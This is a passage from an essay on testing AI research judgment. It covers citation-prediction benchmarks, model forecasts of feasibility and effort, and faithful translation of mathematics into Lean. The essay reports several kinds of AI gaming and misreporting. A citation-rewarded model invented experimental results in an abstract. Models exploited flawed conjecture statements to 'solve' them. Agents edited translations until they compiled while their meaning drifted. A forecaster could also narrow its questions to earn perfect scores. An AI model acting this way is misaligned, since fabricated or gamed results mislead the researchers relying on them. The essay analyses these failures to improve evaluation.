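Models' accuracy depends on which outcome they predict, even when the question format stays the same. In *SciImpact*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on seven outcomes, always with two options, so chance accuracy was 50%. OpenAI's o4-mini picked the award winner 77% of the time and the more cited paper 69% of the time, but its accuracy was only 60% for mentions in patents and 56% for downloads of AI models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that awards are easier to predict because a small committee decides them and its preferences may be more consistent. They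 also suspect that models recognize papers that led to Nobel Prizes, and that patents depend on things the text doesn't show, such as the state of the market.

The labels can also rank the same work differently. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict journal standing for 998 quantum physics papers from six other features, including citations, and explained only 17% of the variation. A model could therefore be very good at predicting citations and poor at predicting where a paper appeared. Anthropic's TASTE, on which the best model scored 60%, uses another label, the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers.

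Agreement between labels is easier to find at the extremes. Tong and colleagues' citation-trained model scored 88.5% on pairs of papers ranked by ICLR conference reviewers, but the pairs came only from the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions.

### Are citations a verdict on value?

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations over all future years:

$$I(p) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

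where $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations in year $t$. They defend this with an argument from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. There is something to this. A citation count combines the decisions of many researchers, most of whom had some use for the paper, while a journal's decision usually rests on a few reviewers. It also gives testers hundreds of thousands of labels that no expert panel could supply.

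But researchers cite papers for reasons other than value, and accuracy at predicting citations does not show which reasons a model has learned. Suppose the logarithm of a paper's citation count is the sum of its value and its visibility, where visibility covers everything else that attracts citations, such as a fashionable topic or a famous author. Let the two be independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Each then has a correlation of $\rho = 0.71$ with the logarithm of citations, and the chance that it ranks two random papers in the same order as citations do is

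$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi} = 0.75$$

If value and visibility have equal variances, a perfect judge of value would pick the more cited paper 75% of the time, and so would a judge who saw only visibility. The variances may not be equal, but some overlap between the two judges' results is hard to avoid.

Tong and colleagues tested two of these alternatives. They controlled for reputation with 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist co-wrote both papers, in the same subfield and quarter, and for topic with 245 pairs on closely similar subjects. Training still improved both Qwen3 models they tested, by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the models had learned more than which authors and broad topics are popular. However, the papers in a pair can still differ in their other authors, how fashionable their methods are and how persuasive their abstracts are.

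The model also scored 86.3% on papers ranked by online attention, including news and social media. Tong and colleagues present this as a sign that its judgment generalizes, but they say the ranking measures attention, not scientific quality. A model that had mainly learned to predict popularity would also do well on it.

Fashion is harder to control for because it changes. Gong and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 pitches, compared with 58.3% when the same model was trained on recent articles. They attribute the gap mainly to rising standards, but changing topics could have the same effect, and the older training set was also smaller. The *TastyBench* team liked citation speed partly because it favors improvements that other researchers can quickly build into their own work, but that puts slower and more fundamental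 questions at a disadvantage.

These problems get worse when citations become a training target. Tong and colleagues used a small citation-trained model as the reward for a second model, which learned to propose follow-up ideas to recent papers. Three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. But when the reward came from a judge with no citation training, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on learning from citations. The three comparison models also judged which idea would get more citations, the same question the reward was based on.

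Nobody carried out any of the ideas. In one published example, the trained model wrote in its abstract that its method had worked in mathematics, coding and science, although no such experiments had taken place. The untrained version's abstract also contained invented results. One judge preferred the trained model's idea partly because it was "better-branded".

Zhu and colleagues warn about the human version of this problem, Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. If funders used such models to choose projects, researchers could adjust their topics and wording to suit the model without improving the research. A model under training can quickly try thousands of wordings, so it would probably find a citation judge's weaknesses much sooner than researchers. Tong and colleagues suggest carrying out some of the proposed ideas, which would at least show whether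 the ones their judge ranks highest work better.

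## Scoping a question: estimates of feasibility and effort

A well-chosen question can still be too large for the people who want to answer it. Scoping means deciding how much of the question to take on, and it rests partly on forecasts. The hospital has to judge whether a trial on its own wards could detect the effect of a phone call, how many months the trial would take, and whether any data are missing, such as records of patients who return to a different hospital. A tester can eventually check these forecasts against what happens. But the hospital began by wanting fewer returns of every kind, and to judge whether a question limited to heart failure patients and thirty days is still worth answering, the tester has to rely on expert opinion or a proxy label.

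### Marking a forecast

Forecasts of success usually get a Brier score. If $p_i$ is the stated probability that project $i$ succeeds, and $y_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not, then

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Forecasts of whether a project will succeed can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A perfect score is 0. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the project succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On any project, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

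For durations, a natural measure is the log ratio of actual to estimated time:

$$e_i = \ln\frac{T_i^{\text{actual}}}{T_i^{\text{estimated}}}$$

A job that takes twice as long as planned has $e_i$ = +0.69, and one that takes half as long has $e_i$ = −0.69, so overestimates and underestimates by the same factor count equally. The average of $e_i$ measures bias, and the average of its absolute value measures the typical error. A forecaster who estimates double the actual time on half the jobs and half the actual time on the rest has no bias, but is typically wrong by a factor of 2.

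When a forecaster gives a range, the tester can count how often it contains the result. Ranges stated with 80% confidence should contain about 80% of results, and if only 30 of 50 do, they are too narrow. The count is easy to manipulate, though. A forecaster could give absurdly wide ranges for eight projects in ten and absurdly narrow ones for the other two. Statisticians therefore also charge for width. For an 80% range from $l$ to $u$, the interval score is

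$$W = (u - l) + 10 \times (\text{distance by which the result falls outside})$$

and lower is better. If a project takes 34 weeks, a range of 10 to 30 scores 20 + 40 = 60, while a range of 5 to 40 scores 35.

### Do models know what they can do?

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could predict which problems it would solve (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces using differential equations. The list was to include only conjectures that the model gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, with the probability stated for each. The researchers later removed eight problems that someone had already solved and five with faulty statements. The model solved nine of the remaining 87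 (about 10%), compared with an average forecast of 61.7%.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than answering 50% every time. The forecasts may be even worse than this score indicates, because the model had far more than one or two sessions. It had up to three weeks and could run several copies of itself in parallel.

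The forecasts were better at ranking the problems. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. This ranking ability improves the Brier score only slightly. Forecasting the overall success rate of 10.3% for every problem would score 0.093. Replacing each forecast with the actual success rate of its row in the table lowers the score to 0.083, and even that overstates the model's skill because the same nine successes are used both to set the rates and to score them.

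Earlier tests also found that models overestimate their chances of success but have some ability to rank tasks by how likely they are to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, let models read the code before forecasting their success on 100 harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast was 99%, but it succeeded 22% of the time. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, models overestimated their hidden score by 13 to 40 points on average, even after reading the log of their own completed run.

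AI models are no longer all overconfident. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed experiments and forecast whether a particular result would occur. GPT-6 Astra and three other models overestimated the probability, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated it. The Brier score across all models was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such results occurred in other experiments.

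However, an outside model that saw only the original paper and the written plans forecast about as well as the agents that had designed the experiments. Averaging six outside models' forecasts in *rTaste* gave the best Brier score, 0.179. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar pattern in behavior more generally. When models read their own past record, their predictions of their later behavior had a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for a different model reading the same record. These results show little sign of private self-knowledge, so a research group that wants to know whether an agent will succeed may do just as well to ask another agent.

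Training can improve a model's estimates of feasibility. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small model that played text-based games and was rewarded for stating a confidence that matched the outcome. The model learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at them.

### A question too small to fail

All these scores have a loophole. A forecaster who knows the true probability $p$ of success, and states it, has an expected Brier score of

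$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.24 for a project with a 60% chance, 0.01 for one with a 99% chance and zero for a certainty. A system that may choose its own questions can therefore get a perfect score by narrowing each one until success is certain. For example, the hospital could ask whether a nurse can reach one patient by phone this month, instead of whether phone calls prevent returns. The system would correctly predict that the project would succeed and take an afternoon, but nobody would learn anything useful.

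Khaitan and colleagues asked for half of the conjectures to be at least somewhat known in the field, so that the model couldn't fill the list with easy, obscure ones. That helps, but how well known a problem is gives only weak evidence of its value.

Barkan and colleagues closed part of the loophole by choosing the tasks themselves. They offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for success, cost $1 for failure and paid nothing if declined. The model could complete half of the tasks, so accepting or declining every contract had an expected profit of zero, while perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were reasonable given the probabilities they stated, so the poor results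 came mainly from overconfidence.

The contracts test whether a model declines the right tasks. They can't test how it narrows a question, because it has no way to rewrite an offer and every success pays the same. A test of narrowing could start from one concern and several versions of the question, from very broad to trivial, each with a known result. These are invented figures for the hospital:

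| Version of the question | Value if answered | Chance of success | Cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes at discharge would prevent returns among all patients? | 100 | 10% | 8 | 2 |
| Do phone calls prevent returns among heart failure patients? | 40 | 60% | 8 | 16 |
| Can a nurse reach one patient by phone? | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The system would forecast the probability of success for each version of the question, then pick one. Its Brier score would cover all the forecasts, so picking an easy version would not improve it. A separate score would measure the value gained from its pick, which would be zero for a trivial question.

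The estimates of feasibility and effort in such a table can come from records or simulations, but the value of each answer is a matter of opinion. In a simulated hospital, the tester could measure some of that value by giving each answer to a fixed program that sets discharge policy and counting how many patient returns the new policy prevents. This would work for questions that serve a decision, but not for much of pure mathematics, where no decision depends on the answer.

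A question can be worth asking even when success is certain. The hospital can be sure that reading last year's charts will show how many returns were heart-related, and that number may be valuable. But a system makes a mistake when it ensures success by dropping the part of the question that mattered.

### How long it will take

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias known as the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross studied it in a 1994 paper.

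In early 2025, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared software developers' forecasts of how AI would affect their speed with measured times. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the main results. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 1.19/0.76 = 1.57 times what they had forecast, a log ratio of 0.45. After the work, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39%, so the developers' familiarity with the work may have made their forecast a little more accurate.

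AI agents make the opposite mistake and overestimate how long their own work will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5's typical estimate for short tasks was about six times too long. When asked which of two tasks would take longer, models were nearly always right on random pairs but did little better than chance on pairs chosen to be hard.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, repeated the exercise with newer agents on 222 tasks, from exam questions to programming and research:

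| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Average bias | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 times too high | factor of 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 times too high | factor of 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 times too high | factor of 2.6 |

A manager could remove much of Sol's error by dividing its estimates by three. The other two agents have less bias, and most of their error is scatter that no single correction can fix.

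The comparison has a flaw that may exaggerate the bias. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long they would need to complete each task, but measured how long the agents worked before stopping. An agent that gives up early, or wrongly thinks it has finished, therefore appears to have overestimated the time it needed. In a related experiment, Fable 5.1 scored 36% on one computer task when told to work for 15 minutes and 100% when told to work for an hour, though nearly two thirds of tasks got the same score at the longest requested duration as at the shortest. It would still be better to compare forecasts only on tasks the agent completed, and to report the failures separately.

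### Is anything missing?

A plan can also fail because it lacks a necessary fact. QuestBench tests whether models can identify the missing fact. Each puzzle lacks one fact needed to solve it, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it from a list. For example, if Ann has twice as many apples as Ben and the goal is to find how many Ann has, the right question is how many Ben has. The right question follows logically from the puzzle, so scoring requires no judgment. Models did very well on school mathematics but got only 40–50% of the logic and planning puzzles right, sometimes failing on puzzles they could solve when given the missing fact.

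Even so, QuestBench makes the job easier than it is in practice, because the prompt states that exactly one fact is missing and lists the options. The hospital gets no warning that it has forgotten about patients who return elsewhere. The conjectures in the study by Khaitan and colleagues are closer to real conditions. Three of the 100 were not clear true-or-false questions, and two others left out a condition that the original problem required. The model solved both by exploiting the omission. In one case, the wording allowed a constant to be zero, which left the equation with no real content.

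### Predicting the result

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out may not need to run it. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models answered 14–26% correctly and human experts about 20%. Models and experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered infeasible and about 80% of the time on those they considered feasible. Models were right about 20% of the time even when they rated both feasibility and their confidence as high.

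The experts' ratings are therefore far more useful for scoping than their answers, because a laboratory could use the ratings to decide which experiments to skip. The saving would be small, however, because no more than a fifth of the experts' answers can have been in the group that was 80% correct, given that accuracy was 20% overall and at least 5% at every level of feasibility.

In TasteVal, the test that has a model direct a separate coding agent, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 runs. Each model read the description of the experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. The error on each experiment was

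$$\frac{|\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}|}{\text{average change between earlier scores in the run}}$$

with a cap of 2. Simply repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561.

No forecaster could reach zero error, because an experiment's score varies between runs. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this variation by repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds. They calculated that even a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average score would have an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error at about 0.41. Measured against zero instead of 0.211, the improvement would be only a third. The real limit is probably somewhat higher than 0.211, because the coding agent can also carry out the same description in different ways, which the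 repeats didn't measure.

Models are slowly getting better at predicting scores, by about 0.05 a year. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. Their efficiency at directing experiments has been doubling every three months, so most of that efficiency gain probably comes from something other than better prediction.

### What a forecast would have saved on 4,000 problems

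Successes in research are much easier to find than failures. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems in August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many others it had tried without success. OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 372 families of related results from roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

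This suggests a success rate of about 9%, but the figure is rough. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that some of the results are progress rather than full solutions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. The model may therefore have solved some lesser problems too.

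Suppose that there were 372 successes and that every attempt took three hours of computing, the average OpenAI gave for its results. The whole run would then have taken 12,000 hours, or 32 per success. A perfect forecast would have saved the 10,900 hours spent on failures. For a more realistic one, suppose OpenAI had been able to rank its problems as well as Sol Ultra ranked the conjectures in geometric analysis, where the 17 most promising of the 87 problems contained four of the nine successes:

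| Problems | Attempts | Successes | Hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most promising fifth | 782 | 165 | 14 |
| The rest | 3,218 | 207 | 47 |

Trying only the most promising fifth would have saved 80% of the computing but lost 207 results. An attempt is worth making when its chance of success times the value of a success exceeds the value of the computing it uses, so skipping the rest would make sense only if a result were worth less than 47 hours of computing. Results on long-standing open problems are worth far more than that, so OpenAI was probably right to try everything.

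The same forecast would matter much more if each attempt took a mathematician a year. The most promising problems would then take about five years per success and the rest about sixteen, and hardly anyone could try them all. Forecasts of feasibility are most useful when each attempt takes a lot of time or resources, as it does for a hospital planning a two-year trial.

Researchers could also use the run to test estimates of feasibility, by giving the 4,000 problems to a model whose training ended before October 2026 and asking how likely the OpenAI model was to solve each one. Answering 9.3% every time would score 0.084, so a useful forecaster would have to beat that. The researchers would need the full list of failures and a stricter definition of success than "solutions and progress". The data could not yet test estimates of effort because, according to Engadget, OpenAI did not release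 the computing time for individual problems.

A smaller but cleaner record will come from a fixed set of open problems for tracking what AI can solve, described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). The research organization tests major new models on every problem, with four attempts each and a limit of a million output tokens per attempt. A forecast about one of these problems can therefore specify exactly which model will try it, how many attempts it will get and how many tokens it can use.

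### Feasible for whom, and when?

Feasibility depends on who does the work. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime*, Claude Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer when asked how long a skilled professional would need than when asked how long it would need itself. Both estimates could be right. A forecast can be checked only if it specifies the worker, the budget and the date.

AI has made the date of a feasibility estimate more important. On September 8, 2026, a week after Khaitan and colleagues' experiment ended, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations describing fluid flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof came from an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A mathematician who thought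 in August that no available model could do this may have been right about those models but still have given bad advice about what to work on. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that AI models also consistently overestimate how long scientific advances will take.

When models improve quickly, a project can finish sooner by starting later. If new models halve the time a project needs every three months, a project that would take twelve months starting today would take only six starting three months from now, and would finish nine months from today. Few projects speed up this predictably, but an effort estimate that ignores the start date can be badly wrong.

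Human baselines also go out of date. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable and thinks the refusals probably make AI look less helpful than it is.

### Projects that never finish

When a team abandons a project, nobody learns how long it would have taken. Leaving such projects out of the data makes estimates look more accurate than they were. Suppose a laboratory expects ten projects to take ten weeks each. Six finish, after 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 weeks, and the laboratory drops the other four after 15 weeks each. The median of the finished projects is 11 weeks, close to the plan. But the dropped projects would all have taken more than 15 weeks, so the median for all ten is at least 14.5 weeks.

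Statisticians handle this with survival analysis, which treats the time spent on a dropped project as a minimum duration instead of as missing data. The standard methods assume that a dropped project would have taken about as long as other projects that had lasted to the same point. But researchers usually drop a project because it is going badly, so even the corrected estimate is likely to be too low. The same problem affects success rates. A model that failed to solve an open problem in three hours might have solved it in thirty, and researchers can't tell from the record of the attempt whether the problem was hopeless.

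A tester with enough money could pick some of the abandoned projects at random and pay for their completion. Random selection avoids the bias of researchers, who would probably revive the most promising projects. With AI agents this is affordable for many tasks, because the tester can restart the agent from where it stopped and give it more time.

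## Representation as translation: stating mathematics for a proof checker

Once a question is small enough to tackle, someone still has to choose how to state it. For the hospital, that meant choosing variables and a statistical model, and reasonable people could choose differently. Mathematics allows a clearer test of this skill, because a mathematician can write a theorem in a formal language that a computer reads, and a tester can check whether the translation is faithful, meaning that it says the same thing as the original. AI systems now do much of this translating, which is called autoformalization.

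### What a proof checker verifies

The tests in this section all use a language called Lean. The author writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms or earlier results. The kernel can have bugs, and in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that exploited one. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the disproof also passed an outdated version of an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers have fixed the bug in Lean's kernel, and a proof that several current kernels accept is very unlikely to contain a mistake.

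It can still be a proof of the wrong statement, because the kernel only compares the proof with the formal statement, not with what the author meant. Take the claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every n. In Lean, it becomes:

```
theorem looks_true (n : ℕ) : (n - 1) + 1 = n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) start at 0. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean sets 0 − 1 to 0. Consider the statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every n in ℕ. It holds at n = 5, since 4 + 1 = 5, but at n = 0 the left side is 0 + 1 = 1, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it. Requiring n to be at least 1, or using the integers, would fix it.

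The same convention can make a false claim provable. In ordinary arithmetic n − (n + 1) is always −1, but in Lean's natural numbers it is 0, so the kernel would accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every n. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists other such conventions, such as setting division by 0 to 0 and giving the value 0 to the integral of a function that has no integral.

Contradictory assumptions also produce empty theorems, because anything follows from a contradiction. "Every natural number below 0 is prime" is a theorem because no natural number is below 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a case from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. One problem involved the smallest period N of a repeating sequence, and its translation required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and it always counts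 as a period because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the requirement, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any combinatorics.

A false statement usually comes to light when someone tries to prove it, but one that is too easy may go unnoticed until its proof turns out to be suspiciously short. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that the AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only in a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

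### Four ways to mark a translation

The loosest test is whether the translation compiles, meaning that Lean can read it as a well-formed statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions, all of which compile, of the textbook theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One is correct. Another omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, so it is false for the empty set. The third requires only that for each point there be some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself.

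*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens by having AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and test its own code, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements. Two model judges also accepted the translation for only 57.7% of the statements, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were wrong. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but nearly half of that gain came from translations the judges rejected. An agent that keeps editing until the error messages stop can produce a translation that compiles but has a different meaning from the original statement.

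Requiring translations to compile also excludes some good ones. A misspelled name or a change in Lean's library can make a good translation fail, and the library changes so quickly that a benchmark can stop compiling within months.

Back-translation is a stricter check, in which a model turns the Lean code back into English and the tester compares the result with the original. This can reveal a missing condition, but a model that reads (n − 1) + 1 = n as ordinary arithmetic will reproduce the original sentence exactly and hide the error. Back-translation can also make a faithful translation look wrong, because Lean's library often defines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. For instance, it defines limits using objects called filters, so an accurate back-translation of a first-year calculus statement may look nothing like the original.

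A model can also compare the Lean code directly with the original. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each compiling translation from 0 to 10, and a translation was accepted if both gave it at least 9. On 59 translations by Aristotle, the results matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections, so rejections were wrong more often than acceptances.

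People find some of these cases hard too. One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Lean defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions but lacks the identity, which makes the translation false. The two models graded this translation 6 and 10, and the three reviewers graded it 10, 5 and 2.

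A judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. Suppose a share $e$ of the compiling translations are wrong, and the judge rejects a share $f$ of the faithful ones and accepts a share $m$ of the wrong ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}$$

With $f$ and $m$ both at 10%, 79% of rejections are correct for a translator that gets 30% wrong, compared with only 8% for one that gets 1% wrong. Something similar happened when GPT-5.2 alone judged two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and accepted 83% of the statements from each. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations that had compiled, and classified only 4 as translation errors. Since 94% and 96% of the newer models' translations compiled, their accuracy is probably well above 83%. How far above is unclear, because nobody reviewed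 the accepted translations and Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

### Proving that two statements are equivalent

A tester who has a trusted Lean version of the statement can check a new version by proving that each implies the other. This test can accept a version with an unrelated meaning, even though it seems to be the strictest option. For example, "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent because both are true, and Lean can prove each one without using the other. A stronger prover makes the problem worse because it can do this for more pairs of statements.

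In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol try to prove equivalence for 104 pairs of statements that did not mean the same thing. When the prompt asked only for a proof that compiled, with no restriction on method, the model proved both directions for 45 of the pairs.

Their solution is to restrict how one statement may be turned into the other. A proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite a phrase using an equation or equivalence from Lean's library, change variables, or weaken the statement, for example by dropping part of its conclusion. It needs a chain of such steps in each direction. A program then inspects the finished proof to check that it really used the other statement. They compared three versions of this approach on 407 equivalent pairs:

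| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted |
|---|---|
| BEq+, an earlier program | 245 (60%) |
| SemantEq's own search | 266 (65%) |
| Proofs written by GPT-5.6 Sol, inspected by SemantEq | 330 (81%) |

Even the best method wrongly rejected about a fifth of the pairs, usually because the inspection rejected a valid proof. The method that inspects GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, but the way these pairs were identified weakens that evidence. Human annotators had originally labeled all 104 as equivalent, and Li and colleagues rechecked most of them because SemantEq had failed to accept them. Pairs that SemantEq had wrongly accepted were much less likely to be rechecked. The 832 pairs that the annotators had labeled as non-equivalent from the start provide better evidence. SemantEq's search accepted none of them, and BEq+ accepted 8.

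Proof-based equivalence also depends on the reference being correct. If the reference contains a mistake, a translation with the same mistake passes and a correct one should fail. The reference is itself a translation, so someone has to check it by one of the weaker methods.

### Errors in the answer key

Such mistakes can last for years in benchmarks. miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, came out in 2021. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 that nobody could prove as stated, and *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) says researchers were still reporting new errors in April 2025. ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, has also needed a corrected edition.

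Newer sets have similar problems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) takes 50 theorems from a leading journal. People wrote and reviewed the Lean statements, and then Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found mistakes in 11 of them. In another 7 cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The set tests proving rather than translating, but it shows that even careful human translators can get about a fifth of the statements wrong.

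| Benchmark | Size | Task | Best result | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook statements | 227 | Translate | 83% accepted by GPT-5.2 | 18 originals false or missing context |
| ProofNetVerif | 3,752 pairs | Judge a translation | 66% of equivalent pairs accepted, no false acceptances | 102 of 471 "faithful" labels changed |
| *Annals* theorems | 50 | Prove a supplied statement | 40 proved, by Axiom Prover | 11 mistranslated, 7 missing an assumption in the paper |

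The ProofNetVerif row covers only the part of the test set that Li and colleagues could run on their version of Lean. A perfect judge of equivalence would have accepted 369 of the 471 pairs labeled "faithful" (78%). Not all of the other 102 labels were annotators' mistakes. The annotators compared each translation with the original English, while Li and colleagues compared it with the Lean reference, which may sometimes have been faulty.

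Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked five benchmarks with programs that look for typical errors, such as subtraction that might fall below 0. Across 13 overlapping editions, they got 4,833 warnings and 398 defects that a computer could confirm. FormalMath, the largest set with 5,560 problems, had 141 confirmed defects. Half of the 398 were in ProverBench and had a different cause. Its files contained declarations that Lean treats as true without proof, so a prover could cite them instead of working out a proof.

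These errors can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible as written. Two provers had solved none of them before the correction, and afterwards one solved 3 and the other solved 2. A translation that is weaker than the original makes the problem too easy, and correcting such statements in ProofNet lowered the provers' scores. The two kinds of error can partly cancel, so an overall score can look reasonable despite them.

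Open problems are especially risky to translate because they have no known proof that could expose a mistake. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection had 3,604 statements in October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections to faulty translations.

### The AI-written proofs of autumn 2026

These difficulties matter more now that AI systems produce proofs faster than people can read them. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) proposes four questions about such code, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes: whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the accepted axioms, and whether a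 second kernel agrees. The Artificial Wasteland website applied these questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody has yet answered all four questions. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not promised more, and the Xena Project has no reason to expect the other checks to fail.

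To answer the first question, a reader only has to understand the statement and the definitions it depends on, not the proof. This makes very long proofs easier to trust. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the help of Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any person could read.

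Sometimes even the statement is long. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines beyond the standard library just to state. The company Axiom Math has proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena Project knows of nobody who has carefully checked those that define the exceptional "sporadic" groups, and considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because if one of those definitions were wrong, the list would probably be missing a real group and the theorem would be false.

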